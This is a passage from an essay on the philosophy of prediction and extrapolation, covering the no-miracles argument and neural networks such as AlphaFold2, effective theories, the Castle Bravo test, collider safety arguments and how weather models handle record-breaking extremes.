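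Douglas and Magnus mention that historians and philosophers still disagree about whether Mercury was a use-novel success. Einstein already knew the figure. When he calculated it from an earlier version of his theory, he got only 18 arcseconds, and he counted this failure among his reasons for abandoning that version. The philosopher John Worrall counts a success as use-novel if scientists didn't *need* the fact to build the theory, and they could have built general relativity without it. That is a good reason to be impressed, but it doesn't quite settle the matter, because someone who tries many theories and keeps the one that fits has used the fact, even if none of the theories contains an adjustable number.

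### Two formulas without a theory

Le Verrier had a reason to look for his planet at about twice the distance of Uranus. Since the 1770s, astronomers had known a simple formula for the distances of the planets, the Titius–Bode law:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ.

It gives the distance in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. Venus has n = 0, the Earth n = 1, and so on. Mercury is an exception, for which you leave out the second term.

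| Body | n | Formula (AU) | Actual distance (AU) | Known when the formula appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | yes |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | yes |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | yes |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | no (1801) |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | yes |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.6 | yes |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | no (1781) |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | no (1846) |

By 1801, the Titius-Bode formula had correctly predicted the distances of Uranus and the dwarf planet Ceres, and both predictions were novel in the temporal and the use-novel sense. If Uranus could have been anywhere between 12 and 30 AU from the Sun, a random guess would have had only about a 4% chance of coming as close as the formula did. But the formula put Neptune nearly 9 AU too far out.

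In 1885, the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off. In nanometres, it is

wavelength = 364.56 × n² / (n² − 4).

With n = 3, 4, 5 and 6, the formula gives 656.2, 486.1, 434.0 and 410.1, which almost exactly matched the four lines Balmer knew. With n = 7, it gives 397.0. A colleague told him that astronomers had already measured this line and several others in the light of stars, and the formula matched those measurements to within about a tenth of a percent. Balmer also suggested replacing the 4, which is 2², with other squares. Physicists later found those series in ultraviolet and infrared light.

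Balmer's formula and the Titius–Bode law both passed new tests, although each had been fitted to a few numbers with no known reason why it should work. Balmer's formula matched its original data to within a few parts in a hundred thousand, while the Titius–Bode law was 5% off for Mars. An accidental formula is much less likely to achieve the closer match. But you can't tell from precision how far a formula will keep working. The limits of Balmer's formula became clearer in 1913, when Niels Bohr derived it from a model of the atom and calculated its constant from the mass and charge of the electron and Planck's constant. The derivation showed that the formula applies only to atoms with a single electron. No comparable derivation of the Titius–Bode law exists.

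### The no-miracles argument

The *no-miracles argument* is an attempt to turn predictive success into a reason for believing theories. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave its best-known version in 1975. *The probabilistic no miracles argument* presents it as the claim that science's success would be a mystery if our best theories were not true. A version that relies on novel predictions goes like this:

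1. The theory has made many correct use-novel predictions.
2. If the theory is at least roughly true, such success is likely.
3. If it is not even roughly true, such success is very unlikely.
4. Therefore, the theory is probably at least roughly true.

Passing a test that false theories rarely pass doesn't show that a theory is probably true, because that also depends on how common true theories are. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 candidate theories are true, and that 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones pass the test. Then 95 of the 100 true theories pass, but so do 495 of the 9,900 false ones. Only 95 of the 590 theories that pass, about 16%, are true.

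Further tests help if they are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't make a false theory more likely to pass the next. If the 590 theories take another such test with the same pass rates, about 90 true theories and 25 false ones remain, so 78% of the survivors are true. After a third test, 99% are true. But a formula that happens to describe the planets out to Uranus would pass any number of tests on those planets, so those tests are not independent.

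Another objection, the *pessimistic induction*, comes from the history of science. In 1818, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, but an experiment showed the spot. Fresnel thought that the waves travelled through the ether, an invisible substance filling all of space, but physicists later concluded that no such substance exists. Many other theories were successful in their day and turned out to be false, so today's theories may be false too.

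Defenders of the argument usually reply with *selective realism*, the view that success supports only the parts of a theory that produced it. The prediction of the bright spot required Fresnel's wave mathematics, which physicists kept. But critics have counterexamples here too. Le Verrier, for example, used some false assumptions about Neptune in his calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gauvain Leconte concludes more modestly that predictive success shows that some part of a theory is true, but not which part. That is little help with extrapolation, because anyone applying the theory to a new case needs to know which parts they can rely on there.

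### Extending the argument to AlphaFold2

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, discuss an attempt by the philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) to apply the no-miracles argument to AI. Rowbottom and his colleagues accept the base-rate objection to arguments about a single theory. They therefore use a *frequency-based* version, which also takes into account how many theories in a field succeed. Let h be the chance that a roughly true theory succeeds, l the chance that a false one does, and s the share of all theories in the field that succeed. The share of theories that are roughly true is then

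(s − l) / (h − l).

In the paper's example, a roughly true theory has a 90% chance of succeeding (h = 0.9), any other theory has a 10% chance (l = 0.1), and 30% of all theories in the field succeed (s = 0.3). These figures imply that a quarter of the theories are roughly true, and that a successful theory has a 75% chance of being one of them. The argument from success to truth can therefore hold even when most theories in the field fail.

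This answers the base-rate objection only for someone who knows l, which can't be inferred from success rates alone. If false theories succeeded 30% of the time, we could make the same observations in a field with no true theories. For AI, even s is hard to find out because, as Duede notes in a different context, nobody has a record of the countless failed attempts to train a reliable network.

To extend the argument, Rowbottom and his colleagues replace "roughly true theory" with "AI system that accurately represents what it makes predictions about". Their main example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In CASP14, a contest in which systems try to predict structures that laboratories have measured, its typical error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The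 runner-up's was 2.8. They answer three objections:

- **A network contains no sentences, so nothing in it can be true.** They reply that accuracy is enough. A map isn't a sentence either, but it can show correctly how long a river is.
- **Representing something requires an intention, and networks have none.** They reply that leading theories in the philosophy of mind explain how brain states represent things without appealing to anyone's intentions, and that these theories could apply to networks too.
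- **Nobody can point to a theory inside a network.** They reply that scientists don't make predictions from isolated theories either. Le Verrier needed Newton's law, estimates of masses, a simplified model of the solar system and mathematical approximations. The argument has always been about the accuracy of the whole apparatus.

The argument about AlphaFold2 is meant to be as good as the no-miracles argument for scientific theories, but not necessarily sound. Someone who rejects its conclusion could therefore take this as a reason to reject the no-miracles argument for scientific theories as well.

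The claim about representation remains controversial. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval (2026) argues that scientists who apply a general-purpose network with few theoretical constraints don't do the interpretive work that makes something a scientific representation. In *Explaining AI’s successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) defend the weaker claim that predictive success supports the existence of *quasi-representations*, internal structures that would count as representations if they were *about* something. Their example is the weather-forecasting system GraphCast. A pattern inside it could correspond to a storm and help produce the forecast without being about the storm in the way a meteorologist's thought is.

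This avoids a difficult dispute and leaves out little that matters for extrapolation. Someone who wants to rely on GraphCast in unusual weather needs to know whether its internal structure will still match the atmosphere, but doesn't need to know whether that structure is about the atmosphere.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the success of neural networks to argue that their internal activity corresponds to real things in the world. *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (Hooker and Hooker, 2017) treats the same success as a challenge to realism, because learning algorithms can predict accurately without any account of what exists.

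The orbit experiments described earlier support the more cautious reading. The network that seemed to fit ellipses did represent the shape of the orbits in its data, but its accuracy was not evidence that it represented anything like Newton's law. The no-miracles argument could establish that the network had the shape right and still give no reason to trust it after a collision. Success is unlikely if a network gets everything wrong, but not if it gets right only what it needs for the cases people test.

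### Whether held-out data are novel

Pizzochero and Ratti argue that a network's correct answer on held-out test data is not a use-novel prediction, even though developers did not use the data to adjust the weights.

Researchers trained a network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using up to 32,000 small images from one Dutch hospital. Its average AUC-ROC was 0.98 (1 is perfect) on images from two slides they had held out. The score fell only to 0.94 on 34,904 images from another hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

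In Pizzochero and Ratti's view, training selects a network for fitting the patterns in its data, not individual images. A held-out image from the first hospital contains the same patterns as the training images, both the signs of cancer and the hospital's staining. A correct answer is therefore an accommodation, even though the network has never seen the image. An image from the other hospital shares the signs of cancer but not the staining, so a correct answer is partly an accommodation and partly a prediction. If an image shared no patterns with the training data, a correct answer would be a pure prediction, but the network could get it right only by luck.

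This seems right about extrapolation but too dismissive of held-out data. A network that had only memorised its training images would fail on new ones, so the held-out test does rule out pure memorisation. But it can't distinguish between rules that give the same answers throughout the first hospital, such as one that relies on the cancer and one that relies partly on the stain. The other hospital's images can help with that, but they can't distinguish between rules that give the same answers at both hospitals, and they give little reason to trust the network on a different type of tissue.

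The philosopher Mario Alai's idea of *functional novelty* describes the difference more precisely. A fact is functionally novel for a theory if scientists did not need it to build the theory, if it was improbable beforehand, and if it differs in kind from the facts they did use. The last two conditions are matters of degree. Held-out images meet the first condition but barely meet the third. Images from another hospital meet the third somewhat better, and a correct prediction about a different organ would meet it better still.

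Pizzochero and Ratti also tried to measure how novel each case is. Before giving its answer, their network converts an image into a list of 512 numbers, and images that it treats alike get similar lists. Their *prediction score* is the average distance between a new image's list and those of the most similar training images, rescaled so that 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. When they used the ten most similar training images, the median score for images from the other hospital was 0.11 for those the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. Among the correctly classified images, the network was less confident about those with higher scores. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that networks succeed mostly on cases close to their training data and tend to fail on those that would count as real predictions.

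They also checked whether this holds for a larger model, Meta's protein model ESM-2, which has 650 million weights. They took 300 proteins that entered a public database in 2026, about five years after ESM-2's training data ended. They hid 15% of each protein's amino acids and had the model fill them in. The median score for the 5,583 correct answers was 0.17, which again suggests that the proteins resembled the model's training data.

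The scores are weaker evidence than they look because they depend on the network's own measure of similarity. If the network doesn't distinguish an important difference, it will place a new case close to familiar ones. In the cancer experiment, correctly classified images from the two hospitals had almost the same scores, even though the hospitals stained their slides differently. Pizzochero and Ratti take this to mean that the correct answers at the second hospital were mostly accommodations. It could also mean that the score barely reflects the change of hospital. Lower scores indicate greater familiarity, but a score near 1 may be almost impossible for any realistic image, so the scale doesn't show how much familiarity a score of 0.11 indicates.

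Pizzochero and Ratti argue that this standard does not turn Einstein's predictions into accommodations, even though starlight and planets obey the same gravity, because he did not choose his theory only for its fit to data. He also relied on general principles, for example that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. These principles limited what the theory could imply about light, whereas the constraints on a typical network are generic and have nothing to do with its subject. This may be the most important difference between a theory's success and a network's. When a theory's principles imply an answer in a new kind of case, that answer can be wrong, so success there is evidence for the principles. A network also gives an answer in every new case, but usually there is no principle behind it that success could confirm.

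Rowbottom and his colleagues reject the suggestion that a network's training explains its success. In an analogy they borrow, a tough selection process explains why the Wimbledon finalists are great players, but what makes each of them great is their technique and athleticism. Similarly, training explains how developers obtained a successful network, but something about the network itself must explain why it succeeds. This is a good answer, but it doesn't identify what that feature is. A player selected on grass may owe their success to skills that are much less useful on clay.

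Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that defenders of the argument face a dilemma. If success means pure use-novel prediction, networks almost never have it. If correct answers under changed conditions are enough, networks have it, but selection for shared patterns explains their success, so it is no miracle. They still think such answers should raise our confidence in a network. If it still recognises cancer when the stain changes, it probably relies on something other than the stain. This conclusion is sensible, but it supports trust only where the same features matter and the network has already coped with the other differences.

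The test results must also play no part in choosing the model. Pizzochero and Ratti made no choices based on the second hospital's results. If developers trained a hundred networks and kept the one that did best there, they would be using those results to select a model, much as Einstein used Mercury's orbit to choose between versions of his theory.

For large models, people often don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell whether a test question was new. Dates can help, even though philosophers have mostly lost interest in them. Douglas and Magnus point out that it is much easier to establish whether a prediction came before the evidence than whether scientists used the evidence. A protein entry added to the database after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data. But the new protein may be closely related to an older one, so the model may still have relied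 on familiar patterns even though it can't have memorised that entry.

### An instrument, an expert or neither

If success proves only this much, trust in a network needs some other support. Duede, who rejects the comparisons with instruments and experts, starts with *brute induction*, his term for relying on a record of success alone. He thinks a network's test record is not enough, partly because several rules can fit the same tests, as with the cat photos. In many fields, rare events are also common as a group, even though each may be improbable, and there are so many possible ones that even a large test set misses most of them.

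People have trusted some instruments without understanding them. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody had an adequate theory of how lenses work. Duede argues that this was justified because a physical process connected the object to the image, whatever anyone's theory was. Once observers had found the conditions under which a telescope worked, they could rely on it in those conditions. A neural network runs on a physical computer, but its reliability depends on the function it has learned, and no comparable physical process links that function to what the network makes predictions about.

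The contrast is less sharp than Duede suggests. Without a theory of optics, Galileo also had to assume that his lenses would bend light from Jupiter the same way as light from a nearby tower. But that was a single, plausible assumption about glass and light. To trust a neural network on new inputs, people have to assume that a function with millions of adjustable numbers will keep working, and they often can't say what in the function would make it do so.

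Experts are also opaque to most of the people who trust them. A physicist may believe a theorem without being able to follow the proof, because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed it. Duede thinks this is reasonable only because the proof exists and somebody can check it, since appeals to authority have to end with a person who has the evidence. Nobody can inspect a neural network's reasons, if it has any. Methods that show how the output would change with the input don't reveal those reasons, just as guessing how a mathematician would have answered a different question doesn't reveal the mathematician's reasons.

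Since Duede wrote this in 2022, language models have begun to write out their reasoning. If a model writes a proof, mathematicians can check it like any other, even if the model found the answer in a different way. But a reader can't confirm a medical forecast from the text alone, so it matters whether the written reasons are what produced the forecast, and they may not be, even if they look plausible.

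Duede expects new grounds for trust in networks to come from experiments on the networks themselves. In *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, Rathkopf (2025) thinks that some scientific systems already offer grounds for trust beyond brute induction. For example, AlphaFold's training penalised physically impossible structures, such as two atoms too close together. The evidence for these physical limits comes largely from outside the training data, so they are a modest counterpart to Einstein's principles.

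Rathkopf's other example of a safeguard is screening uncertain answers. AlphaFold 3 can invent a detailed structure for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape, but it also gives each part a confidence score, which tends to be low for parts like these. GenCast, a weather-forecasting system, produces many forecasts from different random starting points. If they disagree, forecasters know to be careful. In tests, the amount of disagreement closely matched the size of the errors.

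These safeguards address part of Duede's worry. Physical limits apply to unfamiliar proteins too, so they support a little extrapolation based on theory. But they only rule out impossible structures, and many possible ones remain. The confidence scores have weaker support outside the tested domain, because researchers have only confirmed their reliability on proteins and weather they have already checked. Forecasters who use GenCast find out within about two weeks whether its warnings were accurate, and can stop trusting them if they were not. They could not check a thirty-year forecast that soon, so they would have to trust both the forecast and its confidence score.

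## Known limits, and the chance that the theory is wrong

Scientists can sometimes calculate how large a theory's errors will be in untested cases, so they don't always have to take its reliability on trust.

Take kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it is moving. In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m and speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². In Einstein's special theory of relativity, the figure is

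(γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. The table gives both values as multiples of mc².

| Speed | Newton | Relativity | Newton's value is too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of c | 0.0000500 | 0.0000500 | 0.0075% |
| 10% of c | 0.00500 | 0.00504 | 0.75% |
| 50% of c | 0.125 | 0.155 | 19% |
| 90% of c | 0.405 | 1.294 | 69% |

Writing the relativistic value as a series shows how the error grows:

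½mv² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …).

An engineer who can tolerate a 1% error can therefore use Newton's formula up to about 11% of the speed of light. The Earth orbits the Sun at 0.01% of the speed of light, where the error is less than one part in a hundred million.

A physicist in 1850 could not have made this estimate, because it comes from relativity. Newton's formula contains no special speed to indicate the range above which it fails. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, calls such limits *extrinsic*, meaning that scientists can discover them only by measuring where the theory fails. A theory has *intrinsic* limits if its own structure indicates where it will probably fail, before anyone has done experiments there.

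The physicist of 1850 could still have suspected that ½mv² was only the first term of a series, with an unknown speed V in place of c. Suppose measurements at 30 km/s had confirmed the formula to one part in a million. If the first correction is about (v/V)², V must be at least 30,000 km/s, and the formula should be accurate to about 1% up to 3,000 km/s. The physicist could then have extrapolated usefully to speeds a hundred times higher than any tested, without knowing about relativity.

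But the physicist would have had a good reason to reject this series. In Newton's mechanics, velocities add, so someone who walks forward at 1 m/s on a train moving at 20 m/s passes the trees at 21 m/s. If that is exactly right, and the same laws hold on the train and on the ground, the energy of a freely moving body must be proportional to v². To foresee the error, the physicist would have had to doubt a principle that every measurement supported.

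### Theories with a built-in limit

An *effective theory* is accurate within a limited range, ideally with an estimate of its error near the edge of that range. Baron, Le Bihan and Read, in *Scientific Theory and Possibility*, apply the term to practically every successful theory we have. Rivat reserves it for theories with intrinsic limits, which are more useful for extrapolation.

Rivat shows how to turn Newton's law of gravitation into such a theory. Physicists add every correction that the theory's symmetries allow, in powers of an unknown distance r₀:

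F = (Gm₁m₂/r²) × (1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + …).

They then determine r₀ and the first few coefficients by experiment. Far outside r₀, the corrections are tiny and each is much smaller than the one before. Near r₀, the corrections are all about equally large, so a prediction would require measuring infinitely many coefficients. The formula therefore shows roughly where it stops being useful, as long as the coefficients are close to 1.

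For the Sun, general relativity gives an r₀ of about 3 km. Astronomers could have estimated it roughly without the theory by fitting the first correction, with a₁ = 1, to the unexplained part of Mercury's orbit, which gives about 9 km. At Mercury's distance of 58 million km, either value makes the correction less than one part in five million.

Particle physicists use the same idea with energies instead of distances. They choose a *cutoff*, an energy Λ (lambda) above which they don't trust the theory, and write predictions at a lower energy E as a series in powers of E/Λ. If the first unknown term is proportional to (E/Λ)², it changes the result by about one part in 10,000 when E is a hundredth of Λ.

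For example, Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, has one constant, which corresponds to an energy of about 300 GeV (billion electronvolts). At several hundred GeV, the theory gives probabilities above 100%, so physicists knew that something new had to appear by that energy. In 1983 they found the W and Z particles, with masses of about 80 and 91 GeV. As Rivat notes, new physics doesn't have to start exactly where the old theory breaks down. Fermi's theory had still worked very well for the decay of a neutron, which releases less than a thousandth of a GeV, because at that energy the mass of the W changes the result by only about one part in ten billion.

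Physicists can explain why such unknown particles usually matter so little at low energies. The philosopher James Fraser (2018), in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism*, describes the method, known as the *renormalization group*:

1. Start with a model that includes all processes up to the cutoff.
2. Calculate the combined effect of the processes with the highest energies.
3. Remove those processes from the model, and adjust the strengths of the remaining interactions to make up for them.
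4. Repeat the procedure at lower and lower energies.

For large families of models, all but a few of the interaction strengths become negligible along the way. In the simplest case, only a mass and one interaction strength still matter. Models that are very different at the cutoff then make practically the same predictions far below it, apart from the values of those two numbers, which physicists can measure. Similarly, an engineer who knows the density and viscosity of water can calculate its flow through a pipe without knowing anything about molecules.

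### How much this allows people to believe

Philosophers have used these results to defend *realism*, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. *Realism Proliferation* objects that calling a theory approximately true gives no information about where it fails. Selective realists, who trust only the parts of a theory responsible for its success, tend to identify those parts after a better theory has arrived. Fraser argues that the renormalization group lets physicists identify them in advance. A theory's implications about processes near the cutoff hardly affect its successful predictions, so those predictions don't support these implications. There is much better reason to believe what all the models in the family imply about larger scales. Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, adds that a theory's breakdown is informative because it shows the scale at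 which physicists will need to modify or replace it.

Rivat doubts that realists can say what these theories are true of. Quantum field theories describe fields that have a value at every point of space, however close together the points are. But that description extends to arbitrarily small distances, where the theory is supposed to be unreliable. The alternatives, such as particles or fields on a grid, also have problems. Rivat suggests that realists could treat a description as true only at a given scale.

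In *Effective and selective realisms*, Dougherty finds a problem in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons. The theory's predictions are correct to one part in ten billion, but if physicists impose a cutoff in the most straightforward way, the probabilities of all possible outcomes no longer add up to 100%, even at low energies. Dougherty does not consider this fatal, but thinks realists may have to rethink how they read a theory's mathematics.

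There is also more than one version of the renormalization group. James Fraser's argument uses one that removes detail step by step. *Renormalization group methods and the epistemology of effective field theories* (Adam Koberinski and Doreen Fraser, 2023) says that another version has become the most widely applicable in particle physics. An argument based on removing detail may not carry over to that version.

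These objections are mostly about what exists, and someone who only wants to extrapolate doesn't need to settle them. Laura Ruetsche's worry is harder to set aside. As *Challenges to Effective Realism* explains, the argument covers only a certain space of possible theories, which may not include all the relevant ones. If the true theory is outside that space, the argument doesn't show that the theory's effects fade at low energies. A physicist in 1850 was in this position, because the symmetries of Newton's mechanics excluded the correct theory of motion.

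*Challenges to Effective Realism* replies that physicists have scientific evidence for the space of theories they consider. This seems reasonable for particle physics, where experiments have very thoroughly tested the principles these theories share, including relativity. But the error estimate is then only as reliable as those principles.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, under the code name Castle Bravo. Its designers had predicted a yield of five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but it produced 15.

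The usual explanation is that the designers left out a process. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which releases tritium for fusion when a neutron hits it. The designers supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert, but fast neutrons can make it release tritium too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a good theory that people applied through too narrow a model.

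Lithium-7 does not explain why the Castle Bravo bomb test was so much more powerful than predicted, so the test is not the ideal example it would otherwise be. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Within months of the test, physicists raised their estimate of how readily it produces tritium by more than a factor of six. But when researchers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, simulated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with different programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculation, perhaps in how it described materials under extreme conditions, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

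Ord and colleagues also mention Lord Kelvin, who used the Earth's loss of heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. They blame his error on radioactivity, which heats the Earth and was unknown at the time. But adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation hardly changes his answer. His more serious mistake, which the engineer John Perry pointed out in 1895, was to assume that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction. In both cases, people found a process that the calculation had left out and wrongly assumed that it explained the failure. A scientist who corrected only that omission would have trusted the next calculation too much.

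The important omission in the Bravo test concerned the fallout. Scientists had predicted its pattern by scaling up that of a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert, and the prediction left the inhabited atolls clear. They were still clear when others repeated the scaling with Bravo's actual yield, which was nearly 14,000 times larger than that of the Nevada explosion. The actual fallout contaminated the atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

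According to *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a US defence report, most of the radioactive debris rose into the stratosphere, and the forecasters had not adequately considered fallout from there. They couldn't have learned about this from the Nevada explosion, because the cloud from such a small bomb stays far below the stratosphere. The report argues that the atolls would have been contaminated even if the yield had been as expected, since a 7-megaton bomb in the same test series produced a cloud of similar height.

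The planners knew that their calculations might be wrong. They had little confidence in scaling up from Nevada, so they asked the bomb's designers for the highest yield that safety measures should allow for. Eleven days before the test, the designers gave an upper limit of about 15 megatons, though they did not expect to reach it. William Ogle, who led the scientific task group, had already told his staff to use an even higher figure when setting distances for aircraft. According to the report, this may have prevented deaths in the explosion.

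### From one in a billion to one in a million

Ord and colleagues offer a way to put a number on such doubts. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. This is really the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

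The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The two terms are then

- 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion, and
- 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A more precise calculation would hardly reduce that risk, but having other people check the argument could.

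One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because the theory is inadequate, because the model leaves out something important, or because someone makes a mistake in the calculation. For example, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

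A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. The correction hardly matters for ordinary probabilities. The same doubts would change a stated risk of 10% by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Applying it to particle colliders

Some people have feared that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, for example by creating *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State relied on the fact that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space. If these collisions made dangerous strange matter, it would have destroyed stars, and astronomers would see the explosions. The analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year.

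Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the calculated risk.

A general argument of this type, that the Earth and other bodies have survived cosmic rays so far, turned out to have a gap. If such collisions regularly destroyed planets, anyone alive to study the question would be on a planet that had survived by luck. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for the effect and got an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

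For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, people worried more about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a major safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The chance of an error in any chain of human reasoning is far higher than that.

The written analysis doesn't depend on that number. It argues that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter within its lifetime or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The conclusion fails only if all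 three arguments fail. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The arguments share some physics, so they are not fully independent, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

Ord and colleagues still found the analysis insufficient. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths to run the LHC, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 0.15 in a million, given the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to assume it was.

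A flaw in a safety argument does not make its conclusion false, and Tegmark and Bostrom's correction lowered the estimated risk. A disaster would also require several unlikely things to be true of nature at once. A risk estimate well below 0.15% therefore seems defensible, but it is a judgment about physics, not a result of the safety calculation. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, although nobody would have survived to report one.

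Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific ways they might cause harm.

### Where a network stops being reliable

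An ordinary network has no counterpart to the cutoff. It produces an answer for any input it can process, and nothing in its weights marks where those answers stop being accurate. In Rivat's terms, its limits are extrinsic. Researchers have several ways to estimate a network's uncertainty or detect unfamiliar inputs, but these methods provide a different kind of information from an error bound based on theory.

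A common check is to train several networks on the same data and see whether they disagree. In the pendulum example, the straight line and the parabola that fit the student's measurements disagree widely at 90°, so the student has good reason to trust neither. But the true value is outside the range of the two predictions. If the student had fitted ten parabolas, their predictions would have agreed closely and all been wrong. Networks with similar designs and the same training data can likewise all make the same mistake, such as underpredicting record-breaking weather.

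*Conformal prediction* adds an error margin with a mathematical guarantee to each of a network's answers. Developers measure the network's errors on cases they have set aside, then find a margin that covers 95% of them, with a small adjustment for the number of cases. If a new case is drawn at random from the same source, the margin will include the true answer at least 95% of the time, however bad the network is. For the pendulum formula, with test swings spread evenly between 0° and 10°, the margin would be about 0.17%. At 90°, the formula's error is about a hundred times larger than that margin. Developers can adjust the margin if some kinds of input become more common, but not for kinds of input that never occurred in their data.

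Other methods measure how far a new input is from the training data, as with the prediction score for the cancer images. But knowing which differences matter is hard. In the cat-and-dog example, a photo with a different corner pixel is almost identical to a familiar one, yet a network that relies on that pixel would misclassify it. A photo of a cat on a snowy roof might look very unfamiliar and still be classified correctly. For Newton's formula, relativity identifies speed as the difference that matters and implies that a body's colour is irrelevant.

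A simple inequality shows what is missing. Suppose a network's error on a tested input is at most e, and a new input is at a distance d from it. Then

error on the new input ≤ e + (N + T)d,

where N is the fastest the network's output can change per unit of distance, and T is the fastest the *true answer* can change. Researchers can calculate a limit on N from the weights, though for large networks it is usually too high to be useful. They can't get T from the weights, because it depends on the subject and not on the network. For the pendulum, mechanics provides it. For a drug's effects over thirty years, no comparable theory exists.

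The formula from Ord and colleagues also applies to confidence scores. Suppose a network's score implies a 0.1% chance of error. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the new input differs from the tested ones in a way that makes the score meaningless, and that the network is wrong on 30% of such inputs. The chance of error is then 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 1.6%, which is about 16 times what the score implies. A hospital that later learns the correct diagnoses can estimate the 5% and the 30% from its records. When nobody can check the answers, both numbers would be guesses.

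## Theory-based and learned models compared outside their data

Weather forecasting allows a direct comparison between a theory and neural networks, because both predict the weather for the same days and measurements soon show which was closer.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a model called HRES, which uses physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. Its grid squares are about 9 km wide, so it uses approximate formulas for smaller processes, such as those inside a cloud. Learned models such as GraphCast contain no physical equations. They take the state of the atmosphere, output its state some hours later, and repeat the step to forecast further ahead. They are trained on about forty years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with an earlier version of ECMWF's physical model, so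 physics influences them only through their data.

### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on weather more extreme than the training data. They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they looked up the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017, the training period of nearly all the models. They counted any 2020 value beyond these extremes as a record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

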